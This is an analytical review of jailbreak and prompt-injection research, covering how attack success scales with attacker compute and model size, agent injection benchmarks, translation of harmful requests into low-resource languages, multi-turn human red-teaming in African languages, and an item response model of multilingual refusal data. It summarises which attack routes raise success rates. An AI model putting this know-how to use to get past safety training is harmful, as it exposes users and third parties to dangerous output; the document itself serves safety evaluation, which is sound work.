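
An attacker who can afford more computation can search longer for a string that works. Write κ for the computation spent on an attack and ρ for the probability that it succeeds. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines of the form

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b.

The left side is the logit of attack success, which is the logarithm of its odds. Raising 10 to the power of each side gives odds of 10ᵇκᵃ. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the odds by ten. A success rate of 1% would rise to about 9%, and another hundredfold increase would take it to about 50%. The success rate grows roughly as a power of κ while success is rare, and the failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of κ once success is common.

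This is close to the one-parameter item response model, with the logarithm of computation in place of attack strength, but here the slope a belongs to the language model rather than the item. If slopes differ between models, one model can be safer than another against attacks that use little computation but less safe against attacks that use a lot, so a ranking at one amount of computation may not hold at another.

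Larger models usually had shallower slopes when Howe and colleagues measured attack computation as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model. Exceptions included steeper slopes for larger Pythia models on spam under the gradient-free search. At a fixed model size, adversarial training did not let defenders keep pace with attackers. If defenders doubled the computation used for adversarial training, attackers could keep their success rate at 2% by less than doubling their own. Increasing model size shifted the balance towards defenders, who could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued well beyond the sizes tested.

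### Jailbreaks within model families

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five sizes of DeepSeek model on a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows how often plain requests and three kinds of attack succeeded on each size.

| Parameters | Plain request | Gradient-optimised text | Visual encoding | Persuasion |
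|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.9% |
| 7 billion | 40.9% | 43.1% | 40.9% | 20.6% |
| 8 billion | 41.6% | 44.7% | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| 14 billion | 41.6% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 40.0% | 55.3% | 45.0% | 19.4% |

Success rises most clearly with model size for the gradient attack, from 33.44% to 55.31%, although the 14-billion-parameter model does not fit the trend. Compared with a plain request, the attack lowered success by about one percentage point on the smallest model and raised it by 15 points on the largest. Persuasion worked less well than a plain request at every size. These models answered at least a third of plain requests, compared with only 9.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the "successful" jailbreaks probably did not have to overcome any refusal.

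The rise under the gradient attack is the opposite of what Howe and colleagues found for the Qwen2.5 chat models under the same kind of attack. The two studies used different requests and judges, and only Howe and colleagues excluded requests that a model answered without an attack. Safety training may also explain part of the difference. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's models had received less safety training than OpenAI's, and that larger models need more of it.

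Results from a few model sizes can also suggest that attack success peaks at a middle size. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, asked three sizes of one code model to introduce a security flaw into safe programs. On longer programs, refusals rose from 0% at 3 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion and 100% at 14 billion. On short programs, refusals were 7%, 5% and 100%, and the models produced the flawed code 50%, 94% and 0% of the time. The results for short programs look like the two-step curve because the smallest model often failed at the task, the middle one usually did it, and the largest refused. But the requests had no disguise to decode, and the same models showed no peak on the longer programs.

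Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailBound* that middle-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families, but they warn against reading this as a capacity threshold. Such a pattern can easily arise by chance. If size had no effect and the results fell in random order, the most vulnerable of three models would be the middle-sized one a third of the time. With four sizes per family, the most vulnerable model would be one of the two middle sizes half the time, and this would happen in all three families one time in eight.

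More test requests would make the estimate for each model more precise, but each size would still be represented by one model, which may have had unusually good or bad safety training. Three or four success rates are also too few to properly test the two-step formula, which has four adjustable parameters. Howe and colleagues trained at least three copies of each classifier from different random starts, which shows how much results vary at a fixed size. Convincing evidence of a peak would require several sizes on each side of it and, ideally, repeated training runs.

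### Why parameter count is a poor measure of capability

A model's capability depends on both its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and its Gopher 280 billion, yet Chinchilla used slightly more training computation because it was trained on far more text. McKenzie and colleagues therefore plotted their results against training computation, which they consider a better guide to performance, though still a misleading one across model families. The difference in training text can be much larger. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so their models of similar size differ greatly in capability.

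Later training adds further differences. Among eleven models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, Wu, Wang and colleagues found average success rates from 42.5% to 67.6% for attacks optimised separately on each model. A plot of success against parameter count would show this spread among models of nearly the same size. Even within a model family, developers may give larger models more safety training, in which case size and safety training change together.

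### Longer reasoning

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, without changing its size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found little inverse scaling with reasoning length on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, but did find it on new tasks. In one, models had to count two objects while ignoring irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. Size and reasoning time can therefore affect a model's performance differently.

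Longer reasoning has more often helped against attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning, without training them against the attacks. Attack success fell towards zero in many cases, though not for every attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports similar gains in open models when the attacker cannot see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One plausible reason is that a longer chain of reasoning gives harmful material more places to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

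### Agents too weak to carry out an attack

Agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers, can fail to cause harm because they cannot complete the task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads while working for its user. *AgentDojo* (2024) tested ten models on 629 combinations of a user's task and an injected goal, and found that models better at the users' tasks tended to be easier to attack. Weak agents often accepted the attacker's instruction but failed to carry it out. One injected goal, to book a hotel and send out personal information, never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two.

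In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a relatively weak model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, completed about 25% of users' tasks and 4% of injected ones while under attack. Much of that low attack success rate may be due to the model's general incompetence. But greater skill need not make it less safe, since further training raised its completion of users' tasks to 32% and cut the attack success rate to 0.9%.

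More recent evidence also does not fit the 2024 pattern. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of users' tasks when there was no attack, yet a standard injection succeeded less than 10% of the time without any added defence. One model is not enough to show that attack success falls as capability rises, and its developers may have trained it on similar attacks. But the result shows that a highly capable agent can resist injected instructions that it has the skill to carry out.

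Counting attempts as well as completed attacks helps distinguish lack of capability from refusal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict measure, which counts only injected goals completed with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also counts flawed attempts. A weak agent that obeys an attacker but makes a mistake counts as safe only under the strict measure. Even under the relaxed measure, hesitation can look like resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but it had often put off financial actions because details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act, so that they could separate this caution from resistance to the attack.

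## Harmful requests in low-resource languages, 2023 to 2026

Translating a harmful request into a language that is rare in a model's training data makes the request harder for the model to understand without changing its meaning. The attacker needs only an ordinary translation service.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, set the limit at 0.1% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that most developers train on. They call languages with between 0.1% and 1% medium-resource and those with more than 1% high-resource. Bengali falls below the 0.1% limit even though it has about 285 million native speakers, because the number of speakers doesn't affect the classification. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, count Bengali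 as medium-resource and Hindi as high-resource, each one category higher than in the first study. Averages for "low-resource languages" from different studies may therefore cover different kinds of language.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. They gave each version to GPT-4 as it stood in June 2023 and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators sorted the replies into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear replies, which were nonsense or neither helped nor refused. The table shows results for English and six of the languages. The last column excludes unclear replies.

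| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |

GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in English and about half of them in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It answered 79% of the requests in at least one of the four low-resource languages, compared with 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones. Each of these combined rates allows four tries per request. If the outcomes in the four low-resource languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, so a refusal in one of these languages did little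 to predict the outcome in another.

Attacks succeeded less often in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu, but GPT-4 did not refuse more often in Hmong. Two thirds of its replies in Hmong and in Guarani were unclear. Some repeated phrases or made no sense, and in others GPT-4 misread a word, for example taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. Of its clear replies in Hmong, 86% answered the harmful request. GPT-4 was safer in Hmong than in Zulu by success rate alone, probably because it understood Hmong less well.

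Across these languages, success is highest where GPT-4 could usually understand a request but had apparently learned little about refusing it. This resembles the peak in the two-step model, except that GPT-4 stays the same and the reading difficulty changes. The resemblance is partly arithmetical, because if two thirds of the replies in a language are unclear, at most one third can be successes. An unclear reply also doesn't always mean that GPT-4 failed to understand the request. It often just named the language or translated the request into English, and a correct translation shows that it understood the words. Yong and colleagues did not investigate what caused the unclear replies, but they name mistranslated requests and GPT-4's weak writing in these languages as possible causes.

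They regard the results as a case of mismatched generalisation, in which a model's skills extend to areas its safety training doesn't cover. Many of the harmful replies were coherent and on topic, though less detailed than those GPT-4 gave to a role-play attack in English.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same requests

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 model that then ran ChatGPT, which allows jailbreak success to be compared across two levels of capability. In a first test of 15 requests in 30 languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. For the main test, they collected 315 requests and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target of more than 97% correct. Google Translate put the models' replies into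 English, and GPT-4 then judged them. GPT-4's judgments had agreed closely with those of human annotators in the first test.

The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe reply to a plain translated request, and how often its reply was invalid, meaning irrelevant or incoherent.

| Language | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0.95% | 0.00% |
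| Chinese | 2.22% | 0.00% | 3.49% | 0.00% |
| Thai | 18.10% | 2.54% | 5.08% | 0.95% |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 8.25% | 12.70% | 4.13% |
| Swahili | 7.94% | 0.32% | 6.35% | 1.59% |
| Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Average of all nine | 10.19% | 2.89% | 5.96% | 2.57% |

Better comprehension does not always make translated attacks more effective. In Thai, GPT-4 gave 16 unsafe replies and ChatGPT gave 57, although GPT-4 also gave fewer invalid replies. This is probably because ChatGPT could already read Thai, so GPT-4's greater skill added little to comprehension, while GPT-4 refused more reliably.

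Javanese is the best candidate for the opposite pattern. Both models gave invalid replies more than a tenth of the time, and GPT-4 gave 36 unsafe replies to ChatGPT's 27, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was safer on average, but both models were about three times as likely to give an unsafe reply in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one.

GPT-4 differed from ChatGPT in safety training as well as capability, and Deng and colleagues showed how much safety training alone can reduce unsafe replies. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, 30% of which paired a harmful request with a suitable response. Its average rate of unsafe replies fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When they varied the share of safety examples, the version trained with none replied safely to 82% of plain requests and averaged 47% accuracy on two multilingual tests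 of general ability. The version trained only on safety examples replied safely to 98% but averaged 35% accuracy. The training mix explains both changes, so comparing these two versions doesn't show that lower capability makes a model more robust.

Another experiment shows the effect of reading difficulty more directly. Adding an English role-play instruction to the translated requests raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate to 80.92% and GPT-4's to 40.71%. Translating the instruction too lowered ChatGPT's rate to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was safer because it no longer fully understood the instruction.

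Results from the study's open models show how much weak language skills can distort a safety score. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave unsafe replies to 57% of the requests in English and 23% in Bengali, but 75% of its Bengali replies were invalid and fewer than 2% were safe. SeaLLM-v2, trained for Southeast Asian languages, had unsafe rates of 4% in Thai and 6% in Javanese, compared with 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili. Its developers had extended both its language skills and its safety training to Thai and Javanese, so its low rates in those languages are better evidence of refusal than Vicuna's rate in Bengali.

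### Four African languages in 2026

By 2026, translation alone had become a weak attack on several commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were at least a year old by then. For the single-request tests, they machine-translated Deng and colleagues' set of requests and kept the 47 best translations. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

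Every model had its lowest rate of harmful replies in English. The effect of language on harmful replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a test with so few requests could miss a gap of several points. Language clearly affected how often the replies were irrelevant or nonsensical.

The size of the change since 2023 is uncertain. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low Kiswahili rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT, but that earlier figure was obtained with the added role-play instruction. With plain translation, Deng and colleagues found a rate of 7.94%. The drop in Zulu looks real, from 53% for GPT-4 in 2023 to a maximum of 17.4% in 2026, though the two studies used different requests.

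Attacks spread over several messages worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski first ran 55 of these from a fixed script, machine-translated for the four African languages. Native speakers then improved the opening message and continued the conversation themselves.

| Language | Fixed script | Human testers | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 21% |
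| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 29% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | 2% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 26% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 27% |

In their conclusion, Marx and Dunaiski report increases of 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu. These figures match neither the percentage-point gains nor the relative gains calculated from their results.

They attribute the increases in these two languages to better translation. But success also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. The human testers could adapt to each reply and decided for themselves when a conversation had turned harmful. The testers also tried only three of the seven models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been the most resistant in the scripted test. Any of these differences could have raised the rates. Skill mattered too, since individual testers' success ranged from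 29% to 79% in isiZulu and from 37% to 74% in isiXhosa.

### How poor translation can pass for robustness

In the earlier example of a model trained never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel, a translator might turn "Who is the murderer?" into "Who is the author?" The model will reply with the author's name, and the tester will record a safe response although the model never received the forbidden question. If a model understands every accurate translation and answers 60% of the harmful requests it understands, the attack success rate will be 57% in a language where 95% of translations keep the harmful meaning, and 30% in a language where only 50% do. The model will look much more robust in the second language.

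Some evidence from the African languages fits this account. In the scripted test, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the lowest success rates, the worst translations and more irrelevant or garbled replies. Three measures of translation quality had correlations with success of 0.87 to 0.92. Correlations that high are implausible for individual yes-or-no outcomes, so these probably come from averages for a handful of languages. The target model also tends to read poorly translated languages badly, because translation systems and chatbots both have little text to learn from in those languages. The correlation therefore cannot show whether poor translation or poor reading by the model lowered the success rate.

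Marx and Dunaiski measured translation quality indirectly, by translating each request back into English and comparing the result with the original. An error in the back-translation would make a good translation look bad, while a literal translation that no native speaker would use could still produce nearly the original English.

Poor translation doesn't always make an attack less successful. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. A clumsy translation might obscure the words that would otherwise trigger a refusal while leaving the rest of the request clear enough to answer. The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, but it does mean that an analyst cannot simply assume that poor translation has made the measured success rate too low.

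### Whether the gap with English persists

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, it counted only the requests that the model had handled safely in English. On average, 21.9% to 44.4% of these drew an unsafe reply after translation, depending on the model. This method excludes requests that a model would have answered anyway, but it does not rule out chance. A model whose replies vary will sometimes be safe in English and unsafe in the second language, even if it is equally likely to give an unsafe reply in either language.

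The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were largely the same for every model. Migone found that this shared pattern was confounded with degenerate translations, but that differences in the pattern between models remained after every control. Ranking the models by overall robustness was unreliable, as nine of the ten changed places when Migone estimated robustness in three ways from the same replies.

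These rates are far above most single-request results for the four African languages. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the best translations and used languages that commercial translation services support, whereas a set of 78 languages includes many that models and translators handle less well. The two studies also did not test the same models, so their results do not contradict each other.

Smaller tests of single languages found differences in the same direction as Migone's. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages (Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala). The test used only 14 requests, so one reply changes a rate by seven points, but the gap is several times larger. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and classified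 each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear. Unkad Labs, which publishes the benchmark, warns that a low refusal rate in Somali does not always mean fluent harmful answers, since some replies are poor or unclear.

AI developers still treat the problem as open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, lists translation into lower-resource languages as a distinct kind of failure. Developers' published results can be too coarse to show how large the problem is. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests of plain harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these is a low-resource language by the 0.1% limit, and the card gives only one pooled rate for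 all seven.

When testers used the model directly, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), 94.67% of its replies to harmful requests across the seven languages were harmless. This pooled rate could hide a weaker result in one language. If all seven had equal weight and six scored 97%, the seventh would have scored about 81%. On the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the pooled rate was 99.53%. The same underlying model thus gave harmful replies about one-eleventh as often on the website, so differences in instructions could easily outweigh a modest difference in capability between two products. Needless caution does not explain the high scores, because the model refused none of the harmless requests in the direct test and 0.34% on the website.

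### Translation, comprehension and refusal in one number

Translation adds a third factor to the two-step model:

success = t × u × r.

Here t is the share of translations that keep the harmful meaning, u is the share of those translations that the model understands, and r is the share of understood requests that it answers usefully enough to count as a success. A success rate of 30% could come from t = 0.5, u = 1 and r = 0.6, or from t = 1, u = 0.5 and r = 0.6. In the first case, a translator that always kept the harmful meaning would double the rate. In the second, a model that understood every translation but had the same tendency to refuse would double it. If t = u = 1 and r = 0.3, neither change would affect the rate.

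Deng and colleagues commissioned human translations, which bring t close to 1 and make theirs the cleanest of these designs. Researchers have since fitted an item response model to the same requests. But the scores still mix comprehension with refusal. The "safe" category includes any relevant reply without harmful content, so a model that misunderstands a request and sensibly answers a different question is scored the same as one that refuses. The invalid rate captures misunderstandings only when they produce irrelevant or incoherent text.

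Migone included only requests that were handled safely in English, which removes some of the differences in how readily models refuse but doesn't show whether the translation was accurate or the model understood it. In the African study, the human testers changed the translation and the attack together, so their effects can't be separated. Comparing many languages doesn't separate the causes either, because a shortage of text tends to worsen translation and comprehension, which lowers the success rate, and also to thin out safety training, which raises it. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the requests in Hmong, which could mean that it seldom recognised harm in what it read or that it understood very little.

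## An item response model of safety in ten languages

Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo (2026) tried to separate some of these influences by fitting an item response model to the requests that Deng and colleagues had translated. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, using 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the models were small, fast ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), which produced about 1.9 million replies.

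GPT-5.2 scored the replies on a scale from full compliance to clear refusal, and the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe. Two people who scored 300 of the replies agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. Two other language models scored 9,450 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 94% and 95% of the time. Individual rates still depended on the judge. GPT-4o mini's share of unsafe replies, for example, rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged them instead.

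### The terms of the model

For prompt i, configuration j and language L, the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

This is the two-parameter model with extra terms for language. The first bracket describes the configuration and the second describes the prompt. A prompt's difficulty here means how hard it is to answer safely.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
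| θ_j | Robustness of the configuration |
| δ_jL | How much more or less robust the configuration is in language L than in English |
| β_i | Difficulty of the prompt in English |
| γ_L | Change in difficulty that all prompts share in language L |
| τ_iL | Further change in difficulty for this prompt in language L |
| α_i | Discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates configurations |

For a prompt with α = 1 and β = −2 in English, a configuration with θ = 0.92 answers safely with probability σ(2.92) ≈ 0.95, and one with θ = −0.36 does so with probability σ(1.64) ≈ 0.84. If translating the prompt makes γ + τ equal to 1.5 and δ is zero for both configurations, these probabilities fall to 0.81 and 0.53. The translation divides both configurations' odds of a safe reply by e^1.5, or about 4.5, but the probability falls by 14 percentage points for the more robust configuration and by 30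 for the less robust one.

Discrimination (α) multiplies the shift, so at the study's average α of 2.72, the same translation would take the less robust configuration from 99% safe to 59%. However, a shift of 1.5 is unusually large, since the median size of τ was 0.46.

The scale needs a fixed zero, so the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, the language in which the prompts were originally written. This does not assume that English is the safest language. If a configuration is safer in Bengali, its δ for Bengali can be positive, or the Bengali prompts can have a negative γ or τ.

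The choice of baseline language affects what θ means. For English prompts the formula reduces to σ(α(θ − β)), so θ is the configuration's position on those prompts, although the researchers call it language-agnostic. When they refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the baseline, the rankings by θ had an average correlation of 0.88. Most configurations kept roughly the same place, but "robustness" depended somewhat on the baseline.

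The researchers describe γ as the difficulty of processing a language. Poor comprehension of a language could raise γ if models recognise harm less reliably, or lower it if they misunderstand what the user is asking for. A γ near zero could mean that neither effect is present or that they cancel out.

### Anchor prompts

Suppose every prompt is one unit harder to answer safely in Swahili than in English. Setting γ = 1 and every τ = 0 would describe the data perfectly, but so would setting γ = 0 and every τ = 1. Collecting more replies would not distinguish the two settings, because they predict the same results.

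Psychologists meet this problem when they look for differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that an item is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. A mathematics question about baseball might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are equally good at mathematics. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that if every item may have DIF, an analyst cannot distinguish DIF from a difference in average ability between the groups. A common solution is to pick anchor items and assume they have no DIF. In the Swahili example, the analyst would set τ to zero for the anchors and measure the other prompts against them.

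Zhang and colleagues tried a standard method for selecting anchor prompts, which repeatedly removes items that show DIF. It left them with none, because a prompt that behaved consistently in one language often shifted in another. A looser version found anchors, but they were too similar in difficulty to be useful, and the correlation between γ and each language's average τ was 0.94 in absolute value. They therefore devised their own procedure, which looks for prompts that are relatively stable across all ten languages, and used it to select 40 anchors.

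They also gave τ a horseshoe prior. A prior is an assumption about a parameter's likely values that is built into the estimation. The horseshoe concentrates most of its probability near zero but allows occasional very large values, so it shrinks small estimates of τ towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. This suits a test in which translation changes a few prompts a lot and the rest very little. With the new anchors and this prior, the correlation between γ and average τ was only 0.08. The fit had therefore separated the two terms, though a low correlation cannot show that it separated them correctly.

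To test the anchor procedure, the researchers simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. When half the prompts had shifts like those estimated from the real data, 27% of the selected anchors were faulty, compared with about 50% for anchors picked at random. When half the prompts had shifts that were all in the same direction, 60% of the selected anchors were faulty, worse than picking at random. The realistic shifts came from a fit that already relied on the chosen anchors, so the 27% result is partly circular. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, point out that with real data there is no way to check whether the selection has worked.

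Anchors also don't separate γ from δ. If an analyst adds 1 to γ for Swahili and 1 to every configuration's δ for Swahili, no probability changes. Only the priors on these terms determine how much of a shared change is assigned to the prompts and how much to the models, so the fitted values of either term would be misleading if read alone. δ averaged −0.26 outside English, as if the models were less robust there, but the way the researchers count harder prompts implies that γ was negative, as if the prompts were easier.

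The equation also gives a prompt the same discrimination in every language, which evidence from ordinary capability tests makes doubtful. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted a separate item response model to each language version of two translated tests, using just over 100 language models. On school mathematics problems, the ranking of items by difficulty had an average correlation of about 0.5 between languages, but the correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1. Noise does not explain the low figure, because discrimination estimates from two halves of the set of language models agreed well within a single language.

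A separate statistical check found similar evidence in the safety data. On average, a prompt's discrimination appeared to change in 5.6 of the nine other languages for non-anchor prompts and in 3.0 for anchors. If discrimination (α) does vary by language, the fit has to absorb that variation in τ or δ, which then no longer measure only a shift in difficulty.

Dhar and colleagues also found DIF relative to English in 48% of the mathematics items they tested and 32% of the general knowledge items. Those tests contain no harmful requests, so differences in refusal cannot have caused the shifts. A high τ on a harmful prompt in a given language therefore does not prove that safety training has failed in that language.

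### More failures in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, compared with about six if every language were equally likely to come last. The count stayed between 19 and 22 under the other nine baselines. When each model was counted only once, English came last for six of the 16 models. The researchers also found the pattern in a second, machine-translated set of prompts.

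This result contradicts the usual account, repeated in the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), that models are less safe in low-resource languages. The other 39 configurations failed most in a language other than English, so the result contradicts the account only for a sizeable minority of models.

The clearest case is Grok, xAI's family of models. Across its 16 configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Most of the gap came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe replies 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions gave unsafe replies 10.0% of the time in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

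Other evidence supports the high overall rate for one of the non-reasoning models, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*. On its page for the model, Microsoft reports that its own evaluations found the model less safe than others it offers directly through its cloud service, with a higher risk of successful jailbreaks. This finding is not evidence about the difference between languages. A failure by the developer to test in English cannot explain that difference, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports refusal tests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. It also acknowledges that earlier model cards mistakenly reported results for English alone. It does not list Bengali, Swahili or Javanese among the languages tested.

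Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, found English the safest language for every model they tested, including Grok 3 mini. But they used only 47 prompts per language. At that sample size, a gap as large as Grok's between English and Bengali would be about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily hide it. They also tested different languages and an earlier Grok model, so both results could be right.

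Zhang and colleagues do not know why some models fail more in English. Prompts written in English may work best in English, but they consider this explanation unlikely because all the models received the same prompts and only some families showed the reversal. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a slightly better prompt would make little visible difference to a model that refuses almost everything. They also suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

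The judge is another possible cause. If GPT-5.2 overlooked harmful content in Bengali more often than in English, Bengali would look safer than it is. The human check included only 30 replies per language, which at an unsafe rate of 12% would contain about four unsafe replies, too few to measure how many the judge misses. The three language-model judges also agreed less in Bengali than in English. But to produce the whole gap for Grok, GPT-5.2 would have to miss over 40% more of the unsafe replies in Bengali than in English, a very large error for a model that agreed well with people overall.

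### The incomprehension audit

Poor comprehension could also make Bengali look safe. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that process images and text in several languages, similarly suggests that attack success is low in Norwegian because models have a limited ability to follow instructions.

To check this for Grok, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label replies that showed Grok had not understood the prompt's language, such as statements that it could not read the text, requests for a translation, or replies unrelated to the topic. They then recalculated the unsafe rate without these replies or any that were blocked or invalid.

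| Language | Unsafe replies | Labelled as incomprehension | Unsafe after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension averaged 2.2% across the three low-resource languages, and the correction changed every rate by less than one percentage point. The 0.6% for English is probably mostly labelling error, since Grok reads English well. If so, Grok's incomprehension rate was barely higher in Bengali than in English.

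The audit could miss some misunderstandings, because GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to accept any reply that engaged with the content. If Grok mistook a dangerous request for an ordinary question and answered that question, the audit would count the reply as genuine. But such misreadings would have to be very common to explain the results. If Grok were as willing to answer harmful requests in Bengali as in English, it would give unsafe replies to 22.3% of the requests it understood. An overall unsafe rate of 12.5% would then require it to understand only 56% of the requests and misread the other 44%, while almost never showing obvious confusion.

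Of the three low-resource languages, Grok was most often confused in Javanese, yet it gave more unsafe replies there than in Swahili or Bengali. This also counts against the explanation, because if misunderstanding made Grok safer, it should look safest in Javanese. Three languages provide only weak evidence, but the result agrees with the calculation.

The researchers ran the audit only on Grok, so it provides no evidence about the other four families. They checked for visible confusion but did not test comprehension.

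### Translation errors and outliers

The researchers measured translation quality with four automated tools and compared the scores with τ. Better translations had slightly lower τ, with a correlation of about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

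The weak average relationship could still hide a few serious translation errors. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, even though Deng and colleagues had commissioned human translations. Six of these 40 were among the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ, where about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up.

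The mistranslated Bengali prompt had a τ of 8.2, and the judge scored 57% of the replies to it as unsafe, so the mistake did not make the models look safer. Some of those replies may have been harmless answers to a harmless question. A poor translation can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as hide a real weakness.

The same car prompt also had very high values of τ in Swahili, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. The English wording may be a simpler explanation than seven separate mistranslations. The English verb refers specifically to starting a car without its key, so models may recognise it as a sign of theft more easily than the phrases other languages use. Because τ measures distance from English, one unusual English prompt can produce a high τ in every other language.

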